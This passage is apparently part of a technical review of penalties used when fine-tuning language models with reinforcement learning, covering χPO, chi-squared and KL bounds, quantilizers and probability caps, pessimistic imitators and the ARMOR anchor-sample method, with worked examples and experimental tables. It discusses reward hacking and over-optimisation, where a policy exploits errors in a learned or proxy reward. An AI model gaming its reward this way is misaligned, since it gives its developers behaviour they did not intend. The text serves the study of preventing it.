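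The two comparisons are equivalent for a model that gives one response to one prompt, so the last column has gaps. They differ for agents that use tools, because a small change in what the model writes can change what the tools return. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more as developers train such agents, but they did not test any.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to learning from a fixed set of human comparisons. Its method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing a response's implicit reward of β · log ρ with β · (ρ + log ρ).

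The term ρ comes from a chi-squared penalty and log ρ from a reverse-KL penalty. The method needs both because, under a chi-squared penalty alone, the policy can assign zero probability to several responses, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards from the policy. With rewards between 0 and R, the combined penalty limits ρ to roughly 1 + R/β, whereas reverse KL alone limits it to exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

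The change also affects how much training must shift the probabilities to fit a comparison. In DPO, a margin of 5 at β = 0.1 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 50 nats. In χPO, if the rejected response's probability stays the same, the chosen response only needs to become about 47 times as likely. As in DPO, the log term allows the rejected response's probability to fall towards zero.

If a reward learned from the reference model's responses has root-mean-square error ε on those responses, its average error on the policy's responses is at most ε · √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. With enough preference comparisons, χPO provably does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The number of comparisons needed depends on the well-covered policy's chi-squared divergence.

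They illustrate this with an example that has four possible responses and 100 comparisons. The reference model gives a safe response half the time, each of two risky responses 0.5% of the time, and a bad response the rest of the time. The safe response is worth 0.5, one risky response is worth 1, and the other two responses are worth 0. About 13% of the time, neither risky response appears in the data, so the learner may assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one.

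With that mistaken reward and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the reverse-KL penalty gives the worthless risky response 60% of the time. The policy's true average reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255. Under the χPO penalty with the same β, the optimal policy gives the risky response 3% of the time and the safe one 93%, for a true average reward of 0.47. Raising β to 0.22 increases the reverse-KL policy's average to 0.42. Much of the difference in this example therefore comes from the choice of β.

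Huang, Zhan and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to judge how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
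| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which uses DPO's standard setting, the difference is smaller than the standard errors. χPO's advantage appears when β is badly chosen or training runs too long. At the same β, its policy stayed much closer to the reference model in KL, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. Training for four passes still reduced its win rate at β = 0.05, so χPO did not eliminate over-optimisation. The paper describes the experiment as preliminary, and it tested learning from stored comparisons, not reinforcement learning.

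### Why the guarantee weakens for long responses

The chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1, where KL is the reverse KL in nats. When KL is 1 nat, chi-squared is at least 1.7, and at 5 nats it is at least 147. At 27 nats, the smallest KL at which Wang and colleagues' policies peaked, the factor √χ² in the error bound is at least 700,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

Long responses reach these distances easily. At 0.02 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a ρ of about 500 million. Developers could penalise each token's ratio separately, which keeps the numbers manageable but loses the guarantee for whole responses.

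The estimate is also noisy. In the policy that gives extreme responses 1% of the time, 99 samples out of 100 have a ratio just below 1 and the other has a ratio of 10¹⁶. The estimate therefore misses the problem unless the batch includes an extreme response, in which case the penalty is overwhelming. Even on a single token, a rise in probability from 0.000001 to 0.5 gives a log-ratio of 13 but a ratio of 500,000.

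Errors in tiny reference probabilities also matter more when a penalty uses the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. If rounding changes a reference probability from 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁸, the ratio halves, while the log-ratio falls by 0.69 nats. Clipping the ratio limits extreme values but, as with KL, weakens the penalty on the rarest responses. χPO clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in each comparison.

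### Quantilizers and hard caps

A cap on ρ removes the need for a finite variance. If ρ never exceeds c, no event is more than c times as likely as under the reference model. The average of any non-negative harm is therefore at most c times its average under the reference model, even if nobody has defined or measured that harm. If the reference model does something dangerous once in a million responses, a policy with a cap of 100 does it at most once in 10,000.

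The policy with the highest expected reward under a cap of c samples from the top 1/c of the reference model's responses, ranked by reward, and keeps their original proportions. At c = 100, it samples from the best 1%. This policy is a quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016 and which Laidlaw and colleagues mention as another approach to reward hacking.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit without any training. A response with reference probability p appears among n draws with probability at most np, so choosing the best draw can't make any response more than n times as likely. Yet Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with best-of-n too. Capping each response's probability at c times its reference probability limits harms that are rare in the reference model. But when c is in the thousands, c times the reference model's rate of harm may be 1 or more, in which case the cap doesn't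 guarantee any limit on that harm.

Kwa and colleagues prove a related result about accepting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of true quality and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to the reference model's level, because the responses with the highest proxy rewards are then those with the largest errors. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

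A cap's main disadvantage is that it limits success as well as harm. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy capped at 100 times the reference model's probabilities solves it at most 10% of the time. The cap is also very tight on long text. Under the same cap, the tokens of a 1,000-token response can become only about 0.5% more likely on average. It is difficult to train a network to respect such a limit on every possible response. Best-of-n avoids this training but has to generate n responses for each one it keeps.

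### When the reference model is an imperfect imitator

All of these measures use the reference model's probabilities as the standard of acceptable behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference model that only approximates a trustworthy person. A Bayesian imitator, which averages over many hypotheses about what that person would do, has to assign some probability to hypotheses it can't rule out, and a policy trained for reward can exploit those hypotheses.

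Suppose the trusted person would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million. A policy that always takes that action has an infinite reverse KL from the person's behaviour, but only 13.8 nats from the imitator's. Capping the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's at 100 would limit the action to one response in 10,000, but wouldn't rule it out.

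The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns to it. It asks for help with the remaining probability. For example, suppose three hypotheses give the following probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
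| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 0.7, so the imitator asks for help 30% of the time. The imitator excludes action C because two plausible hypotheses exclude it. If the imitator considers enough hypotheses, a KL penalty measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the trusted person.

This strictness can leave the policy with no good option. The last row adds up to 0.7, so even a policy that matches its proportions exactly has a reverse KL of −log 0.7, or 0.36 nats, which is the smallest possible. If the hypotheses disagreed so much that the row added up to 0.001, the minimum would be 6.9 nats for a single choice. The paper also acknowledges that people may have to keep answering requests for help indefinitely.

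### ARMOR and anchor samples

The methods above mostly try to stop a policy from taking up rare behaviour. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) address the opposite problem, a policy that abandons useful behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with DAPO and no penalty. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at step 140 and then fell. The policy had probably learned methods that worked on the training problems but generalised badly. A flawed reward is a less likely explanation, because a program checked the answers both in training and on the AIME.

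They returned to the peak checkpoint, made it the reference model, and resumed training with different penalty coefficients.

| β | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy fell immediately |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Accuracy improved briefly at best, then fell |
| 1 | Accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving |

Using the original base model as the reference made accuracy fall quickly. After 100 steps, runs with a larger β had a much lower reverse KL from the reference model, but the difference in forward KL was far smaller. The policy was still becoming less likely to produce text that the reference model would have written.

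They attribute the lost variety to the mode-seeking behavior of reverse KL and cite GX-Chen and colleagues, who reject that explanation. The main sweep also used k3 in the loss, where it acts as a forward KL, but a second sweep with k2 had the same result. Both penalties act only on text that the policy still generates.

The remedy is to train on text from the reference model. Each group of 16 responses includes one anchor sample, a correct response written by the reference model. Because the anchor is correct, its advantage is positive and the update makes it more likely. This resembles a forward-KL penalty computed over the reference model's correct answers, since reducing forward KL also raises the probability of the reference model's samples. The anchor's advantage is largest on hard problems. It is 2.65 when only one other response is correct, compared with 0.26 when only one response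 is wrong.

A second change, mixed optimisation, replaces the policy's probability in the clipping rule with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. This widens the clipping range for tokens that are likely under the reference model. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 under the sampler and 0.5 under the reference model. With ordinary clipping in the paper's setup, training stops raising the token's probability at 0.0128. With a weight of 1/16 on the reference model, the limit is 0.022.

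The table compares each run's best checkpoint before the decline with the result of continuing training from that checkpoint with both changes. The scores are averages over three maths tests. QAE, another training method, changes how the advantage is calculated.

| Model and original method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Solved at least once in 16, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% | 45.8% | 60.5% | 62.3% |
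| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1% | 44.8% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6% | 54.3% | 70.6% | 72.2% |

Training with anchor samples alone stayed stable but reached a lower peak. Mixed optimisation alone raised the peak from about 37% to over 40% on the 2024 AIME, but the policy later collapsed. Simply widening the clipping range did not reproduce the benefit. The method also improved a checkpoint from step 200, after accuracy had fallen, but final accuracy was lower than when training started from the peak.

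The reference models need occasional resetting. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, resetting the reference model every 80 to 160 steps worked better than keeping it fixed. With Qwen3-8B-Base, when it was reset at every step, performance rose quickly at first and then declined, and the best runs stopped resetting it after 110 or 180 steps.

The gains are large for the DAPO runs, but the researchers chose every checkpoint by its score on the 2024 AIME, which is one of the three tests. They also adjusted the reset schedule for each model. Selection probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because scores also improved on the other two tests. On general tests of science and language understanding, both models improved after the DAPO runs, while scores fell by one to two percentage points after the QAE run.

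Drawing up to four responses from the reference model for each prompt raises the compute used to generate text to about 125% of the original. Reusing stored samples could reduce this, but only until the next reset. The method also can't anchor a problem that the reference model fails in all four attempts, and the software leaves such problems out of the batch.

*ARMOR* doesn't test whether an explicit forward-KL penalty on the same reference samples would work as well, or whether chi-squared would have prevented the decline. It cites RAPO, which uses a form of forward KL to encourage exploration, and a family of GRPO variants with different divergences, both from 2025, but doesn't compare its results with theirs. Neither Laidlaw and colleagues nor Huang, Zhan and colleagues include forward KL or a cap in their experiments. These results therefore don't establish how the four measures rank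 for training a language model, especially on long responses, where chi-squared's numerical problems are greatest.
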